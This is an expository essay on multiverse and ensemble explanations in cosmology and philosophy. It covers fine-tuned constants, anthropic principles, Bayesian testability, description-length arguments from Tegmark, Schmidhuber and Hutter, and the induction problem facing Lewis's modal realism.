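# Ensemble theories and observer selection: how they explain, what they assume and why they are hard to test

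## What an ensemble explanation is

An ensemble theory explains a feature of our universe by supposing that many universes exist, that they differ from one another, and that observers can exist only in some of them. The ensemble is the collection of all these universes, which physicists usually call a multiverse. Such theories come mainly from cosmology and philosophy. Cosmologists use them to explain why certain constants of nature have values that allow stars, chemistry and life, and a few philosophers hold that every possible world is real. Both fields are divided over these theories. Nobody can observe the other universes, and critics doubt that any observation could count against such a theory.

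### The planetary case

Johannes Kepler wanted to know why there were exactly six planets, the number known in his day, and what set the spacing of their orbits. In the *Mysterium Cosmographicum* of 1596 he explained both with the five Platonic solids, nested inside one another and inside a surrounding sphere. The proportions came out within 10 percent of the real ones, according to *Fine-Tuning, Complexity, and Life in the Multiverse* (2018). His answer was wrong, and so was his assumption that a basic law fixes the number of planets and the size of their orbits. Both depend on the cloud of matter that collapsed to form the Solar System.

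Astronomers do not look for a law that sets the Earth's distance from the Sun, even though life as we know it could not exist here if the distance were very different. There are a great many planets, at many distances from many kinds of stars, and observers arise only on those with suitable conditions, so any observers will find their own planet at a suitable distance. Even without such a law, as Donoghue (2016) points out in *The Multiverse and Particle Physics*, a theory of planet formation could predict the spread of distances across many planetary systems, and astronomers could check that prediction.

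Wilczek's *A Model of Anthropic Reasoning, Addressing the Dark to Ordinary Matter Coincidence* identifies two features that make anthropic reasoning legitimate. There must be many independent realizations, such as many planetary systems, and they must vary in an effectively random way. If every star had a single planet at the same life-friendly distance, the number of stars would not explain that distance, and we would be right to look for a law that does.

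The explanation has two premises. The first is an existence claim, that there are many planets at widely varying distances from their stars. The second is a selection principle, that we should expect to find ourselves only on a planet where observers can live. Given both premises, it is unsurprising that our planet is at a life-friendly distance from its star. Only places with observers get observed, and the resulting bias in our evidence is called an observer selection effect.

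An ensemble explanation differs from deriving a value from a law. Kepler later found a law by which a planet's distance from the Sun fixes the length of its year. Given the Earth's distance, its year can have only one length, and a planet that broke the rule would immediately count against the law. The ensemble explanation of the distance itself allows a fairly wide range of values. It does not explain why the Earth settled into this particular orbit, which depends on the history of the Solar System, but it removes the suspicion that someone or something must have placed the Earth there with us in mind.

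The argument has the same form for universes as for planets, but it has less support. We know that other planets exist because astronomers have seen them. The existence of other universes is the argument's main hypothesis, since nobody has seen one.

### Fine-tuned constants

Physicists are tempted to use ensemble explanations because of the values of certain physical constants. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of the elementary particles and of every force except gravity, has 26 parameters by Donoghue's count, including particle masses and the strengths of forces. The theory does not fix their values, so physicists have to measure them. A constant is called fine-tuned for life, without implying that anyone tuned it, if life could exist only with values in a range that is very narrow compared with the range the constant might have taken.

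Donoghue illustrates such a claim with the up quark. Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks, and the up quark has a mass of about 2.1 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). Adding 1 MeV would make the proton unstable. Adding about 12 MeV, with everything else held fixed, would turn even the protons inside nuclei into neutrons, and there would be no atoms. Since the heaviest quark has a mass of about 170,000 MeV, the range of up quark masses that allows atoms looks tiny. The electron's mass, 0.511 MeV, has a similar limit. If it were above 1.29 MeV, the difference between the neutron's mass and the proton's, hydrogen would decay. The most discussed case is the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space.

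There are reasons to be cautious about claims of fine-tuning. Some constants hardly matter; a modest change in the top quark's mass, for example, would leave atoms much as they are. Nobody knows what range of values a constant could have taken, or whether equal stretches of that range should get equal weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* entry reports Fred Adams's view that the habitable range of parameters is quite considerable, and that a universe with somewhat different values might have offered more opportunities for life than ours. It also reports Victor Stenger's complaint that the usual calculations vary one constant at a time, and Luke Barnes's reply, which cites studies that vary several together and still find a small habitable region.

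Aguirre's *On making predictions in a multiverse* gives four possible answers if the tuning is real: we were very lucky, life would have arisen under almost any constants, the universe was made for life, or there are many universes with different constants. A deeper law that fixed all the constants, of the kind Einstein hoped for, would explain their values but would not add a fifth answer, because, as Aguirre notes, it would still be luck that the only permitted values allowed life.

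### Carter's two principles

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter named this reasoning in a 1973 lecture, published the following year. He started from an older puzzle. The electrical attraction between an electron and a proton is about 10^40 times as strong as their gravitational attraction, and the age of the universe, in the natural time units of atomic physics, is also about 10^40. Paul Dirac doubted that the two numbers just happen to match at present, and conjectured that gravity weakens as the universe ages, so that they always match. In 1961 Robert Dicke showed that ordinary cosmology can explain the match without weakening gravity. Creatures like us contain elements that earlier stars made before they burned out, and we depend on a star that is still burning. We could therefore exist only when the age of the universe is comparable to the lifetime of a star, which is when the numbers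 match.

Carter generalized the point as the weak anthropic principle. *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"* (Ellis, 2011) quotes his statement that our position in space and time is "necessarily privileged to the extent of being compatible with our existence as observers". According to the strong anthropic principle, the universe as a whole, including its fundamental parameters, "must be such as to admit the creation of observers" at some stage.

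The weak principle is a truism. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, himself later described its practical consequence as "almost tautological". It can still correct a mistake, as it did in Dirac's case. The philosopher Earman (1987), in *The Sap Also Rises*, compares neglecting it to fishing with a net that lets through fish under six inches long and concluding that all the fish in the sea are longer than that.

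Much depends on the word "must" in the strong principle. Some readers, most influentially Barrow and Tipler, took it to express a purpose. Carter meant it as an inference. We exist, so the constants must have values that permit us, in the same sense that it must have rained because the street is wet. Read this way, the strong principle is nearly as safe as the weak one and can yield predictions. Ellis gives the example of Fred Hoyle, who reasoned that stars could make the observed amount of carbon only if the carbon nucleus had an excited state at about 7.68 MeV. Experiment soon confirmed this. Hoyle seems to have connected it to life only afterwards, but the inference from carbon-based life to the energy level is sound and requires no other universes.

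Our existence lets us infer something about the constants, but it doesn't explain them, just as a wet street is evidence of rain but doesn't explain it. Carter wrote that turning the inference into an explanation requires thinking in terms of a "world ensemble", which he called a last resort. The strong principle is then no longer a truism, because it depends on the claim that other universes exist. By 1983 Carter would not defend the strong principle with the same conviction as the weak one. He doubted that a finished physics would leave any constants free to vary, and he thought the ensemble "not particularly plausible".

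### Possible universes and real ones

An ensemble explanation has to appeal to universes that exist, not merely to possible ones. The constants could have been different without there being any universe in which they are. *Multiverses and physical cosmology* (Ellis, Kirchner and Stoeger, 2003) separates the two ideas. It first describes a space of all possible universes, in which each point stands for one complete set of laws, constants and initial conditions. It then defines a distribution function over that space, which gives the universes that actually exist and the number of each kind.

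Earman's image of a cosmic dartboard shows why observer selection needs an ensemble to explain our habitable universe. Each point on the board stands for a possible universe, and a Creator throws one dart at random and makes real the universe it hits. If the habitable area is tiny, so is the chance of a habitable universe, and the fact that observers see only habitable universes does not raise it. If instead every point on the board is a real universe, some are certain to be habitable, and the selection principle explains why we are in one of them.

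The distinction creates a problem for the view that everything possible exists. Ellis and colleagues object that this view is vague, because it is compatible with a vast number of different ensembles. Its proponents must also say what counts as possible, and the possible universes must share some laws, or laws about laws, if anyone is to describe them together. Ellis and colleagues also report Jean-Philippe Uzan's remark that the more possibilities one admits, the smaller the fraction that resembles our universe and the more finely tuned our universe appears, which is the opposite of what ensembles are usually meant to achieve.

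### The main ensembles

The most modest ensemble is a single universe much larger than the part we can see, with conditions that vary from region to region. Stoeger, Ellis and Kirchner, in *Multiverses and Cosmology*, call this a multi-domain universe and reserve "multiverse" for universes with no causal connection to one another. They use "ensemble" for both.

Eternal inflation is the hypothesis that the very rapid expansion of the early universe never ends everywhere and keeps producing separate regions, each a universe to anyone inside it. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, compares the new regions to bubbles in boiling water. Cosmologists usually combine eternal inflation with string theory, a candidate for a unified theory of all the forces. String theory seems to allow an enormous number of low-energy states, called the string landscape, each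 of which would give a different set of physical constants. Weinstein (2005), in *Anthropic reasoning and typicality in multiverse cosmology and string theory*, gives the number as perhaps 10^500 or more. The landscape is essential to the combination because, as Ellis notes, inflation alone would not make physics differ from one region to the next. Janssen stresses that neither string theory nor the multiverse has experimental confirmation.

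Lee Smolin proposed that universes reproduce when gravitational collapse into a black hole creates a new expanding region. Constants that lead to many black holes would therefore become common. Ellis and colleagues find the idea intriguing but object that nobody has shown that the physics producing the most black holes also favours life.

The remaining three ensembles are unlimited, meaning that each contains every possibility of some very wide kind. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber considers all the universes that a computer program could generate. The physicist Max Tegmark holds that every mathematical structure exists physically, and that our universe is one of them. The philosopher David Lewis holds that every possible world exists, and that "actual" works like "now", in that each speaker uses it for the world they are in. Unlimited ensembles are attractive partly because specifying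 the whole ensemble can take far fewer bits than specifying a single complicated member.

### Evidence, likelihood and testing

How much an observation supports a theory is a question for Bayes' theorem. Write T for the theory and E for the evidence:

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

P(T) is the prior, the probability we gave the theory before the evidence came in. P(E | T) is the likelihood, the probability of that evidence if the theory is true. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability the theory deserves afterwards. In comparing two theories, A and B, P(E) cancels:

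P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

So the evidence favours whichever theory made it more probable, by the ratio of the likelihoods.

Carter used a loss of grain from a barn to show how selection enters this calculation. The numbers here are only for illustration. On theory A, 90 percent of the animals in the barn are mice; on theory B, 90 percent are rats. The two seem equally plausible at first, so each has a prior of one half. We set a trap and catch a mouse. If the trap was equally likely to catch either animal, the likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of theory A rises to 0.9. If the trap was too small to hold a rat, any catch would have been a mouse, so both likelihoods are 1 and the probability of theory A stays at one half.

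Carter applied the same reasoning to whether life on Earth is evidence about life elsewhere. Whether life arises on most habitable planets or on almost none, the first planet we examine is bound to be our own, which has life, so finding life here does not distinguish the two hypotheses. Finding life on a second planet, chosen at random, would help us tell which is right.

We can also use likelihoods to define a testable ensemble theory as one that assigns different probabilities to the things we might observe, so that some of them would lower our confidence in it relative to its rivals. Ellis and colleagues argue that no direct observation could establish that another universe exists, but an ensemble theory may still have consequences for what we should see in our own. If the value we measure for some constant occurs in none of the universes the theory allows, the theory is false. Aguirre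 argues that a value the theory makes extremely improbable should also count against it. If a theory gave an outcome one chance in a hundred million and the first experiment produced that outcome, we would be reluctant to keep the theory, even if we could never repeat the experiment.

A theory on which everything happens somewhere seems unable to meet that condition, because whatever we observe, some observer in the ensemble observes exactly that. Ellis traces much of physicists' hostility to anthropic explanation to the fact that a multiverse can "explain virtually anything" and so has almost no predictive power. Weinstein accepts a version of this conclusion. In his view, we should apply the weak principle using everything we know about our situation, and then any theory that gives our universe a probability above zero predicts that we will see what we see. Our observations rule out only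 theories that give our universe zero probability, and they don't support the theories that remain.

Part of the difficulty is deciding which probability to use in the theorem. Suppose an ensemble contains six universes, all with observers, and a die lands on a different face in each. It is certain that someone sees a six and that someone sees a one. These certainties cannot be the likelihoods of what we see, because our die shows only one face and the probabilities of its six faces must add up to 1. The natural answer is one in six for each face, but this requires two further assumptions. The first is a measure, a rule that assigns weights to the universes, which here are equal. The second is the typicality assumption, that we may reason as if we were picked at random from some class of observers. Equal probabilities would no longer be the obvious choice if some universes held a million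 times as many observers as others, or if there were infinitely many universes.

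## What the existence claim saves and what has to be added back

Critics often complain that ensemble theories break Ockham's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence, because they explain one universe by bringing in countless others. Defenders reply that a theory's simplicity depends on how much information is needed to specify it, not on how many universes it contains.

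### Description length

The description length of an object is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces it. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, compares two strings of a billion binary digits. One line of code can print a billion zeros. If the digits came from coin tosses, the shortest program will almost certainly contain the whole string and so be about a billion bits long. Even a picture that seems endlessly detailed can have a short description. A short program can draw the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, because one simple formula determines which points belong to it.

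Like the coin tosses, most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, so at most about one string in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits. Likewise, a typical number with a million decimal digits takes about 3.3 million bits to specify. But a one-line program that counts up from 1 will eventually print that number along with all the others. It can be this short because it doesn't have to specify which number is wanted.

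Tegmark applied this to physics in *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*. The equations of general relativity have a vast number of solutions, each a possible history of a universe. The equations alone describe all of them, but describing a particular one also requires the state of matter everywhere at some moment, which is an enormous amount of data. *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009) lists what a theory can leave out as the ensemble grows. It need not specify the initial conditions if space is so large that every initial arrangement of matter occurs somewhere, the constants if every set of constants occurs somewhere, or anything at all if every mathematical structure exists.

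Tegmark's *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) turns the point into an argument for a multiverse. If a complete description of our observable universe takes 10^100 bits, and physicists find a fundamental theory that takes far fewer, then the theory must describe many universes. The remaining bits, which Tegmark compares to a "multiversal telephone number", record which universe is ours. The argument fails if a small program could generate all 10^100 bits, as one can generate the detail of the Mandelbrot set. Tegmark thinks this unlikely, because inflation predicts that the slight initial unevenness of matter was random, and random data cannot be compressed.

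### A program that runs every universe

Schmidhuber's ensemble is the clearest case of a short description of everything. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) assumes that a universe passes through a series of separate moments and that a finite number of bits describes its state at each one. A program can then print the universe's history, one state after another. Since every program is a finite string of symbols, a list of all programs, shortest first, will include one for every universe of this kind.

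Schmidhuber interleaves the programs, because some never stop, and if they ran one after another, the first of those would hold up all the rest. The computer gives every second step to program 1, every second remaining step to program 2, and so on. Program 30 gets only about one step in a billion, but running time is unlimited, so the computer eventually reaches every moment of every computable universe. The interleaving program is very short, whereas a program for just one universe usually has to be long, because most histories, like most strings, cannot be compressed.

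Our laws of physics seem to leave some outcomes to chance, such as when a radioactive atom decays, so a program for our history alone would need a record of every such outcome. The saving comes from leaving out this record, which the interleaving program doesn't need because it produces a universe for each possible outcome.

Tegmark had made a similar case from physics. If quantum mechanics holds without exception, as the many-worlds interpretation assumes, the universe could have started in a simple state and developed into a superposition of very different worlds, whose inhabitants each see only one. Tegmark concludes that the whole superposition contains almost no information, although any single world looks immensely complicated. Ćirković, in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, objects that physics deals with the information inside a single world, and that there is just as much of it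 as before. He compares the superposition to Borges's imaginary library of every possible book of a certain length, which can be described in a sentence that gives no information about any particular book.

### Finding our universe in Champernowne's number

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, develops this kind of objection into a general rule, starting from an ensemble even simpler than Schmidhuber's. The ensemble is a single endless string, 11011100101110111..., made by writing the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) and joining them together. Every finite binary string occurs somewhere in this one, whose decimal version is known as Champernowne's number. If a finite string can record the history of our universe, as a file can record a film, then that record occurs there too. A one-line program would therefore produce a perfect record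 of our universe, and if description length were all that mattered, we would have to prefer that program to any theory in physics.

We can't predict anything from the program, because the same endless string also contains films that match our history up to today and then show the Sun failing to rise tomorrow. To make a prediction, we would have to know where our own film begins. There are 2^n possible films of n digits, and each needs its own address, so a typical address is at least about as long as the film itself. Hutter therefore calls the ensemble a theory of nothing, and he illustrates the problem with the string 001011011. Someone who knew they were at its middle digit could predict 0010 on one side and 1011 on the other, but only because they already had all nine digits.

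Hutter's point applies equally to a single universe. We can read Champernowne's number as an ensemble of separate films or as one very large world in which everything happens somewhere, and either way we have to specify our location in it.

### Counting the address

Hutter's remedy is to include the address in the length of the theory. A complete theory, in his sense, has to specify the initial conditions, the way the universe develops from them, and the location of the observer. Among complete theories that reproduce everything observed so far, he chooses the one for which the sum of the three lengths is smallest:

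Length(initial conditions) + Length(evolution) + Length(location)

The last term, the number of bits needed to locate the observer, is small for any ordinary universe, even a huge one. Hutter estimates that the observable universe has about 10^11 galaxies with 10^11 stars each, and allows for three generations of stars, which makes 3 × 10^22 stars. A theory that produces the whole history of the universe also produces the date on which each star formed, so we can number the stars by age and identify the Sun by its number. That takes log₂(3 × 10^22), or about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person among seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111 bits.

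Hutter guesses that a program for the Standard Model and gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 characters, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. Even the shorter program would have about 16,000 bits, well over a hundred times as many as the address. Making the universe larger hardly changes the comparison, as long as it stays finite. A universe with a million times as many stars adds only 20 bits to the address, because each doubling adds one. A theory with a single star would save the 75 bits for locating the Sun, but it would need far more bits to account for everything astronomers see in the sky.

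The move from an Earth-centred to a Sun-centred astronomy involves the same trade-off. An Earth-centred theory of the planets describes the sky more or less directly, while a Sun-centred one also needs our own position and a conversion from the Sun's point of view to ours. The total description gets shorter if the planetary theory shrinks by more than the length of these additions. The Earth-centred theory also predicted some positions wrongly, and Hutter adds the bits needed to correct such errors to that theory's length.

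We can restate the rule in terms of Bayes' theorem. An address of b bits picks out one place among 2^b. If we were equally likely to be in any of them, the probability of being in ours would be 2^(−b), so each extra bit of address halves the likelihood. The rule therefore penalizes a theory for making our observations rare, as well as for being complicated.

A theory that leaves outcomes to chance needs an extra term to record what happened, which takes about −log₂ P bits if the theory gives our observations the probability P. Hutter's example is a string of the first binary digits of π. The theory that the digits are coin tosses is very short, but it needs one extra bit for every digit observed. The theory that they are the digits of π takes more code but no extra bits, so its total is shorter once the string is long enough. In physics, the same accounting removes the apparent saving from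 claiming that all outcomes of chance events occur. A theory of one universe has to list the random outcomes in the extra term, while a theory in which all outcomes occur needs an address specifying which of them happened to us, and the list and the address are about equally long.

### Why all computable universes add only a constant

Hutter then applies his rule to Schmidhuber's ensemble. Suppose physicists find a program q that computes our universe. The interleaving program runs q along with every other program, so the ensemble contains our universe. To make predictions from the ensemble, we have to pick out the output of q, which we do by specifying q itself. The complete theory therefore consists of the interleaving program, a little code for picking out one universe, the program q, and our location within that universe. This is the ordinary theory plus a number of bits that doesn't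 depend on q.

So the ensemble of computable universes can match any theory physicists arrive at almost exactly, but never beat it by this rule. Hutter still sees a philosophical advantage in the ensemble, because it contains the true theory as long as our universe is computable, whereas a particular theory may later fail. This advantage has no practical value, because the ensemble predicts nothing until we add the pointer, and once we add it, the ensemble can fail too.

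Hutter ranks Champernowne's number far below Schmidhuber's ensemble because he assumes that our universe's address in it is the full, uncompressed record of our universe. Because our universe is regular, a program that computes the record should be a much shorter address, but that program is an ordinary physical theory. With this address, Champernowne's number would also be a fixed number of bits longer than ordinary physics, and all the predictions would come from the address.

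Tegmark would accept most of this arithmetic. In his view, too, the bits that the theory leaves out return in the "telephone number", the address that specifies our place in the ensemble. The dispute is about whether those bits count against the theory. One can argue that they should not, since an address is a fact about us, and astronomy is no worse for failing to single out the Earth. But we can only test a theory together with an address, and if the address's length is ignored, a theory that contains every possible history will fit any observation. Hutter's rule allows an address of any length but counts each of its bits against the theory.

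### The choice of programming language

All these lengths depend on the language in which we write the programs. Schmidhuber considers the choice unimportant because of the compiler theorem. For any two general-purpose computers, some fixed program translates programs for one into programs for the other. If we write K_A(x) and K_B(x) for the description lengths of x on computers A and B, then

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

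where c is the length of the translator and does not depend on x.

But the constant can be large, and the theorem sets no limit on it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) shows how much can depend on it. After ten zeros, most people expect another zero, and in a familiar language such as Python, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. Someone could design an equally powerful language in which "ten zeros, then ones" is a basic instruction. The program for that string would then be the shorter one, so a rule that favours short programs would predict a one. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the made-up colour "grue", which applies to things examined so far if they are green and to all others if they are blue.

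Rathmanner and Hutter reply in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that predictions stop depending on the language as observations accumulate, and that we could feed in all existing scientific knowledge at the start. They also admit that nobody has defined a "natural" machine. Their reply holds in the long run, but how much evidence is needed depends on the constant, which a sufficiently odd language can make as large as we like.

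Only some of the comparisons above still hold if the language changes. Spelling out the entire history of the universe takes so many more bits than stating its laws that no reasonable translator would reverse the order. But Hutter says it would take a major effort just to determine whether string theory or the Standard Model with gravity has the shorter program, and if the two programs differ by only a few hundred bits, the answer could depend on the language. The descriptions of the ensemble of computable universes and of ordinary physics differ in length by a constant, and a change of language can alter such a difference.

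### Shortest programs that nobody can find

There is also no general algorithm for finding the shortest program that produces given data, so, as Schmidhuber notes, physicists cannot expect to find the most compact description of our universe. This is only a limited problem for Hutter's rule, because he applies it to a given set of theories. Anyone can count the bits in two known programs, though they cannot be sure that no shorter program exists.

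The difficulty is more serious for those who want to turn simplicity into a universal method of prediction. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a method in the 1960s, in which each extra bit halves a program's weight. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam to explain why the method must be uncomputable. For any prediction method that a computer can carry out, one can build a sequence by choosing, at every step, a digit to which the method gives a probability of one half or less. A computer could generate this sequence, yet the method never learns to predict it. Therefore no computable method can eventually detect every computable pattern.

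Approximations to Solomonoff's method can be computed, but they lead to the dilemma in Neth's title. The reply to the problem of language was that all versions of the method converge as the data grow. Neth shows that computable approximations do not always converge, so anyone who wants a usable method has to give up the guarantee that the choice of language will eventually stop mattering. That guarantee holds only for the original method, which no one can use because it cannot be computed.

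### Whether brevity is a reason to believe

Even if everyone agreed on the lengths, it would remain unclear why a shorter theory should be more likely to be true. Yet some such preference seems unavoidable. For any theory, we can invent another that matches it until some future date and differs afterwards, and we can't use past observations to distinguish them. In practice, scientists reject the invented theory because it is more complicated.

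Hutter offers a proof that we most likely live in the simplest universe that agrees with our past observations. It assumes that all computable universes exist and that every program up to some very large length L is equally likely to be the one that generates ours. Adding unread digits to the end of a program doesn't change its output, so a program of l bits has about 2^(L−l) longer versions that produce the same universe. A program ten bits shorter than another has about a thousand times as many such versions, which makes its universe about a thousand times as likely to be ours.

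The proof assumes the existence claim, so using it to argue that the ensemble exists because it is simple would be circular. It also depends on assigning equal probability to programs. If we assigned equal probability to strings of digits instead, every continuation of our history would be as likely as any other, and simplicity would not help us choose between them. Hutter considers it safe to assume that the world has some computable structure. That is reasonable, but it is an assumption about the world that the proof cannot establish.

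Sterkenburg relates the argument to the prevailing Bayesian view that every prior expresses assumptions we cannot justify absolutely, and that no universal prior exists. One theorem he presents makes this more concrete. Suppose we give every hypothesis on a countable list a weight above zero and update the weights on the data. If one of the hypotheses is true, the predictions will almost certainly converge to the correct ones. The theorem does not require larger weights for shorter hypotheses, so convergence is no argument for brevity in particular. The predictions would also converge if the largest weights went to a few very convoluted hypotheses, although they might take much longer.

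Some evidence suggests that nature favours simple patterns less strongly than the ideal theory implies. The theory's close link between simplicity and probability holds for machines that can run any program. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) examines more limited systems, in which some simple patterns are improbable. For one simple type of machine, predictions based on complexity were right only 63 percent of the time. The paper concludes that Ockham's razor remains valid in the physical world but that the case for simpler hypotheses is somewhat weaker there.

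### From equations to measures

Tegmark had hoped that an ensemble of all mathematical structures would answer a question from the physicist John Wheeler: if physicists one day find the ultimate equations, why would the world obey these equations and not others? If all mathematical structures exist, nothing has singled out ours, and the question disappears. Page (2007), in *Predictions and Tests of Multiverse Theories*, argues that it returns as "Why this measure?"

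His argument depends on the difference between a theory's prior and a universe's weight. When we compare theories of a single universe, each theory's prior expresses only our uncertainty, but when all the universes exist, their weights are part of the description of reality. If universe n has weight w_n and gives measure μ_n(S) to a set of observations S, the measure of S in the whole ensemble is the sum of w_n × μ_n(S) over all the universes.

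Page constructs a family of ensemble theories to show how much the weights matter. He numbers the universes 1, 2, 3, ... in order of complexity, and in the theory with label m, universe n has the weight (1/m) × (m/(m+1))^n. The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... for m = 1 and 1/10, 9/100, 81/1000, ... for m = 9. Both theories contain the same universes, and so have the same existence claim, but an observation possible only in the simplest universe has five times as much weight in the first theory as in the second. Our observations could therefore favour one theory over the other.

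We also can't avoid choosing a measure by treating all universes alike. Tegmark suggested giving every mathematical structure equal weight, but Schmidhuber points out in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that there are infinitely many structures, so equal weights above zero would add up to infinity instead of 1. In his own approach, each probability distribution over universes is a different theory of everything. Page also sees no way to make a testable theory of all reality without giving it some non-trivial content. In a theory where everything exists, the existence claim has no such content, so the measure has to provide it.

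## Why an ensemble of every possibility predicts disorder unless it is weighted

If a theory in which everything exists has no measure, or has one that treats all possibilities equally, we lose our reason to expect the world to go on as it has. Like the films in Champernowne's number, a great many of the histories in such an ensemble match ours up to this moment and then depart from the laws we know. In some of them, the next apple that someone drops flies off sideways. The people in those worlds remember the same past as we do and trust the law of gravity for the same reasons. If all these worlds are equally real, it isn't obvious why we should expect to be in one where the apple falls.

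### A hundred zeros

Suppose a string of binary digits represents the history of a world, and 100 zeros in a row represent everything anyone has observed so far. If every string has the same weight, the chance that the next digit is another zero is one half, because one string of 101 digits continues with a 0 and one with a 1. The chance of ten more zeros is 1 in 1,024, because only one of the 2^10 possible continuations keeps the pattern. These chances would be the same after a million zeros or after none.

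Weighting all strings equally, which seems neutral because it favours none of them, amounts to deciding each digit by tossing a fair coin, so earlier digits don't help us predict later ones. Russell (2020), in *On the Probability of Plenitude*, describes such a measure for worlds in general. An angel settles every basic fact, such as whether a given particle has a given property, by tossing a fair coin. However many facts we then learn, the probability of the next one stays at one half.

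Russell also considers a looser version, in which the coin may be biased and some facts may affect the probability of others, as long as the probability of a new fact always stays between some small number ε and 1 − ε. An observer in such a world could learn from experience, but would never become more than 1 − ε sure of the next fact, however long a pattern had lasted. Russell uses a theorem of Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi to show that, under any such measure, an infinite world is certain to contain every countable pattern of basic properties. So the measures that guarantee this variety also limit how much an observer can learn from a regularity.

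### Forrest's objection to Lewis

In *Occam's Razor and Possible Worlds* (1982), Peter Forrest used this problem to argue against Lewis's view, modal realism. *Modal Realism and Anthropic Reasoning* (Gómez-Torrente, 2022) reconstructs the argument. It concerns hypothetical subatomic particles that ordinary particles produce but that affect nothing, including our minds. No observation could reveal these "epiphenomenal" particles, and we reject them by Ockham's razor. But for every world that looks like ours and has none of them, infinitely many others look the same and have some, because the particles could come in any number. If all these worlds exist, ours almost certainly contains such particles. Since it is reasonable to reject the particles, Forrest concluded that modal realism must be false.

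Pruss (2001), in *Possible Worlds*, states the objection in terms of the future. Lewis accepted a principle of recombination, on which anything can exist alongside anything else if there is room for both, so any past can be followed by any future. For each world in which an apple falls straight down tomorrow, there are infinitely many with the same past in which the apple takes some tortuous path.

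### Lewis's reply

Lewis (1986), in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, replied that there are infinitely many worlds with the useless particles and infinitely many without them. We can match each world without the particles to infinitely many with them, but we can also match each world with them to infinitely many without. The matching therefore does not show that either set is larger. Forrest would need one set to be larger, and Lewis thought they were the same size.

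Gómez-Torrente explains why using very simple worlds, each specified by whether matter fills each point of space and time. There are as many points as real numbers, and far more ways to choose which points to fill. The number of ways is called beth-two, and Lewis saw no clear need for more worlds than that. We can add particles to an orderly world at any selection of its empty points. There are beth-two selections, each gives a different world, and people's predictions succeed in all of them because the particles affect nothing. Doing the same to a world where order breaks down tomorrow gives beth-two disorderly worlds.

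Two sets of the same infinite size need not be equally probable. Pruss points out that there are as many real numbers between 0 and 1 as between 1 and a million, yet someone who knew only that a number lay between 0 and a million would expect it to be above 1, because the second interval is much longer. Lewis allowed that a natural ordering of the worlds might make a similar comparison possible and so rescue Forrest's argument, but he knew of no such ordering. Without one, comparing the numbers of worlds supports neither side, and Lewis thought we could keep reasoning as we ordinarily do, in what he called "confident hope".

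He also denied that modal realism adds any new reason for doubt. Everyone who discusses possibility agrees that the apple could fly sideways, and someone who believes in only one world still has to say why it isn't one of the many possible worlds where such things happen.

### Whether the reply holds

Pruss argues that disorderly continuations of our past outnumber lawful ones, even if there are infinitely many of each. If our laws are deterministic, only one continuation obeys them, while infinitely many do not. If the laws leave some things to chance, there may be infinitely many lawful continuations, but the laws also limit what can exist, so the number of these continuations is some definite infinity. Disorderly continuations are not limited in this way. Pruss imagines a day when the Earth and the Sun vanish, a cloud of photons dances the polka in their place, and everything then returns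 to normal. The cloud could contain any infinite number of photons, so there are more such worlds than lawful ones.

Gómez-Torrente and Pruss reach different totals partly because they define an orderly world differently. Gómez-Torrente counts a world as orderly if people's predictions come true in it, even if it also contains useless particles. Pruss requires everything physical in the world to obey laws of roughly the kind physicists now study. On that stricter definition, disorderly worlds outnumber orderly ones. Lewis could not dismiss this result because, by Gómez-Torrente's account, he accepted that we ought to believe in the useless particles if the worlds containing them were overwhelmingly more numerous.

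Lewis also counted people across worlds when he argued against the view that one world is actual in an absolute sense. He objected that we would then be remarkably lucky to live in that world, since the great majority of people live in others. The blog post *Shrugging off Sceptical Alternatives* observes that this argument has the same form as the sceptical one. Lewis could answer that one world is far outnumbered by all the others, whereas there are as many orderly worlds as disorderly ones, but this answer also depends on the two infinities being equal.

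Suppose all possible worlds have equal weight. Pruss asks us to imagine a library with a book for every possible world. We read the first thousand pages of one book, and they describe an orderly history. Of the books that begin with these pages, at least as many continue with disorder as with order, so we have no reason to expect order on the next page. Then we learn that this book describes the actual world. Someone who thinks that only one world exists can treat this as important news, because the question is now about real events rather than possibilities. For Lewis, "actual" works like "here", so we have learned only that we are among the people in the book, which hardly makes its later pages more likely to be orderly.

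Pruss doesn't claim to have justified induction, and to that extent Lewis was right that everyone faces the problem. Someone who believes in only one world also needs a prior that favours orderly worlds, but that prior is a judgement about which possibility is likelier to be real. Lewis thinks they are all real, so he needs a preference about which of many equally real people, all with the same memories, he is likely to be. He may adopt that preference, but modal realism gives him no reason to. The reply therefore holds against Forrest's conclusion that we should expect disorder, at least on the looser definition of order, but it leaves the modal realist without a probability for what will happen tomorrow.

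Simon Friederich's version of the objection does not need disorderly worlds to be in the majority. He argues that a true theory of all the worlds should make people like us typical, and that modal realism fails this test because people whose predictions succeed are not a clear majority. Gómez-Torrente answers that the test suits theories in physics, where we don't know the proportions in advance and can favour whichever theory makes us common. Modal realists already have good reason to think that neither the people whose predictions succeed nor those whose predictions fail are a majority, so the test should not be applied to their view. This reply protects modal realism from refutation only because the view makes no prediction that could fail.

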